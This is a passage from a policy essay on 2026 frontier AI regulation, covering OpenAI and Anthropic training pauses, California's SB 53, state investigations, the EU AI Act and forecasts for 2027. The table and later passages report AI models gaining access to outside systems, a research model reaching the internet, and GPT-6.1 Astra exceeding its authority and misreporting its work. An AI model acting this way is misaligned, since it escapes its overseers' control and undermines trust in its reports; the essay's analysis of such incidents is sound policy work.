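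| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the possible hacking ability of its Astra model |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Its models had gained access to outside systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
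| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work |
| November | Anthropic | Early training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | It wanted stronger safeguards first |

Some of these measures used substantial computing power or delayed other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two-week pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, while product teams stopped work on most new features. Competition therefore does not make every burdensome limit impossible.

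But the pauses were short, and each company decided when to end its own. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A regulator with power over the pause could have insisted on checking before training resumed.

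OpenAI had held back models before, according to the newsletter mtslive. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and delayed GPT-4 for seven months of alignment testing. The GPT-4 delay was longer than any of the 2026 pauses, and OpenAI had fewer close rivals when it made that delay. This fits the race argument, though two periods at one company are weak evidence.

### Did anything outside the companies cause the pauses?

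California law may have applied indirectly, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability. On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. If the Preparedness Framework is the framework that counts under SB 53, as the watchdog complaint in February assumed, developing Astra without those safeguards could have broken the law.

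There is little sign that this was the reason. OpenAI did not mention any law in its August post, and the maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a model. The company was also rewriting the framework at the time (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)), which SB 53 allows.

**Investigations** don't fit the timing of the companies' measures well. OpenAI stopped some of its models' work immediately after the July attack, before the coalition of 15 states wrote to it on 3 August. California issued its subpoena at the end of September, when the second pause was under way, and sued in November. Anthropic's measures of February and April preceded the summer's incidents. But the states' letter came before OpenAI announced its first pause, and officials' attention may have influenced how long that pause lasted or how much the company disclosed.

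The companies may also have had political and financial motives. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) suggests that they wanted public favour before the midterms and a good reception for their planned stock market listings. Anthropic announced its November delay eleven days after it went public. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says the offering raised $81.3 billion. A cynic might say that Anthropic waited until investors had paid. But it also chose to accept the drawbacks of a delay as a listed company, without an incident to force it.

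The prospect of legislation may also have led companies to pause, whether they opposed regulation and wanted to show it was unnecessary or favored it and wanted to show that strict rules were workable. Grande (2026), in Law360's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own pauses while calling for tighter rules. Critics quoted by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, say a general slowdown could also protect the leading companies from smaller firms trying to catch up.

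The simplest explanation may be that some dangerous models are also bad products. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Customers would not want an assistant like that. But a company's self-interest protects the public only where a danger also affects its customers or the company itself. It would do less to prevent the release of a model that served paying customers well and occasionally helped someone plan an attack.

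Better evidence may come from internal messages, which California and the FTC can demand and which could show whether executives discussed regulators when they decided to pause. The evidence would also be stronger if a company held back a model that worked well, with no recent incident, while a rival released a comparable one. Anthropic's delay comes closest to this. Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on security by January. A long extension would be stronger evidence of self-restraint than any pause so far.

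The pauses show that companies sometimes restrain themselves without a law, but not that they can *bind* themselves, which would mean stopping even when they would rather continue. Amodei draws this distinction himself in the November essay in which he announced the delay, writing that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law".

### Three forecasts for 2027

People who agree on what has happened since 2023 can still disagree about whether strong law can be had. They can explain the record in at least three ways, which lead to different forecasts.

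One explanation is that legislators pass only what the industry accepts. The Los Angeles Times column on regulation comes close to this view, suggesting that AI companies welcome only rules of their own design. White House adviser David Sacks makes a related complaint from the opposite political side. In AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he dismisses Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

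If regulation can go only as far as industry will accept, it can now go further than before. Amodei now proposes mandatory risk assessments, licensed testers, a government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders say developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. But support for a principle doesn't guarantee support for a bill. Altman suggested licences in 2023, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

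A more hopeful explanation is that weak laws are a first step. Amodei argued for disclosure first and binding limits later, and Alex Bores said that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Anthropic has promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", in which rules tighten as risks grow. Voluntary frameworks appeared in 2023, California made them mandatory in 2025, and Illinois added annual audits in 2026. But no state has yet set a limit on what a company may release.

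Others may conclude that strong law follows a disaster, so defeats beforehand are weak evidence of what will happen afterwards. Nobody prominent seems to have defended this as a forecast for frontier AI, but the newspaper column's examples of mining, the stock market and coal dust support it. American drug law is a better example. By mid-1962 opponents had greatly weakened Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on medicines. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused thousands of birth defects. Congress strengthened the bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

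On this view, the Hugging Face attack was too small to change the politics. That may be right, but anyone can say the same of any accident that doesn't lead to a law. To make the forecast testable, its supporters could agree beforehand on what counts as a disaster, perhaps using SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

| Explanation | What it predicts for 2027 | What would count against it |
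|---|---|---|
| The industry's consent sets the limit | New duties match what the largest developers have publicly accepted; bills they oppose fail or lose their main provisions | A legislature enacts a release ban that OpenAI, Google and Meta openly oppose |
| Weak laws are a first step | At least one state adds audits or minimum standards, and New York uses its rulemaking power | States pass no stricter duties, or Illinois postpones its audits |
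| Strong law follows a disaster | Without a disaster, no government power to block releases; after one, rapid action | Congress or a state creates such a power without a disaster, or fails to act within a year of one |

Some results would fit more than one row. For example, if New York adopted mandatory audits with OpenAI's support, that would fit both the consent and first-step explanations.

### Why the American record can't settle it

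Only about a dozen state bills aimed at frontier developers have attracted much attention. Only two that included a ban on releasing dangerous models reached a governor, and neither ban survived. If such a ban had a one in four chance of becoming law, two failures in a row would still happen more than half the time (0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56). It would take eleven straight failures to reject a one in four chance at the usual 5 percent level. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but Hochul's first proposal copied the law Newsom had signed.

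The bills are also a biased sample. Sponsors write what they think a governor will sign, so the rate at which bills pass partly reflects how well sponsors guess. Wiener's success with SB 53 is evidence that a mild law can pass, but it is little evidence that a somewhat stricter one would have failed, because he withdrew the stricter provisions a week before the final floor votes and Newsom never had to decide on them.

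The laws are too young to judge. SB 53 is the only one of the three main state laws whose developer duties have applied for any length of time, and eleven months is too short for most enforcement cases. The law may have made companies more careful because they feared having to report, or it may have had no effect. A year without a penalty would be consistent with either.

All the evidence also comes from one country, whose president opposes state AI laws and where most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The result might be different in another country or under another president.

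### What Europe has done

The European Union's AI Act shows that a large jurisdiction can enact stronger duties. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

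On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. If regulators punished one breach in ten, that fine would deter breaches worth up to $60 million to the company, while the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 would deter breaches worth up to $100,000.

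A code of practice explains how companies can meet the duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, although the act still applies to Meta. Under the code, signatories are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI would therefore have found it harder than in California to argue that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. But the act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a developer's internal tests.

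The Commission is not known to have fined a frontier developer or restricted a model in its first four months with these powers, though it may have privately asked companies for information. The attack happened about three weeks before the powers began, so Europe had little chance to show what it would do.

OpenAI announced its first pause 16 days after the Commission gained its powers, and it cited no European law either. European enforcement may have influenced what the companies did in the autumn, and American evidence alone cannot rule that out.

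Europe's example weakens the claim that strong law cannot be had anywhere, but it is a poor guide to the United States. Europe has few frontier developers of its own to lobby against the rules, although France and Germany tried to soften them in 2023, partly to protect such companies. A company that disliked an order could also stop selling in Europe and keep operating at home. The process was slow. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine anyone under these provisions.

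### When the only remedy is out of reach

Failed bills cannot refute the claim that only law can bind, just as a lack of surgeons cannot refute the claim that only an operation would cure a patient. But someone choosing what to do today also needs to know how likely a strong law is to pass, and whether anything else would limit the harm in the meantime.

The choice between working for strong federal law and working for voluntary outside testing depends on how much the work would raise the chance of getting each one, as well as on how much each would cut the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong federal law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 80 percent, and that a year of one group's work would raise the chance of getting it by 1 percentage point. That work would cut the risk by 0.8 percent on average. If voluntary testing would cut the risk by 10 percent and the same work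 would raise its chance by 15 points, the average cut would be 1.5 percent, so testing would be the better choice. If the work raised the chance of the law by 2 points instead of 1, the law would be the better choice, with an average cut of 1.6 percent.

If voluntary measures achieved nothing, even a tiny chance of law would be worth more than any amount of work on promises. The pauses suggest that voluntary measures do achieve something, but the withdrawn pledge suggests that they may achieve less as competition gets tighter. Work on voluntary measures should therefore favour ones that are hard to reverse quietly, such as placing outsiders inside the company with the right to publish what they find.

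Voluntary and legislative work can also help or hurt each other. Voluntary frameworks became the model for SB 53, but officials can cite a voluntary accord as a reason not to legislate. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that most people agree the industry needs oversight but few trust the companies or the safety advocates who came from inside them. Even good rules may therefore be harder to pass if people see them as written by Anthropic or OpenAI.

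Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective action, it should push harder for regulation, even in a bad political climate. The same applies to any company that believes this. The record also suggests specific work for people outside the companies, which is worth doing whichever of the three explanations is right. New York's office can require more disclosure without a new statute. California's definition of an incident needs an amendment, and the Hugging Face attack makes the case for one unusually concrete. Illinois needs competent auditors by 2028.

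Preparing for a disaster is different work, because it means drafting a bill before there are votes to pass it. Kefauver's drug bill was already written when thalidomide changed the politics. Legislators who start drafting after an accident may target the wrong thing, as critics of early statutes fear. The release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both depended on a risk that nobody knew how to measure. A group that could specify the tests, the limits and the official who would apply them would make a stronger bill more useful if a chance to pass it came, even if no legislature would do so in 2027.
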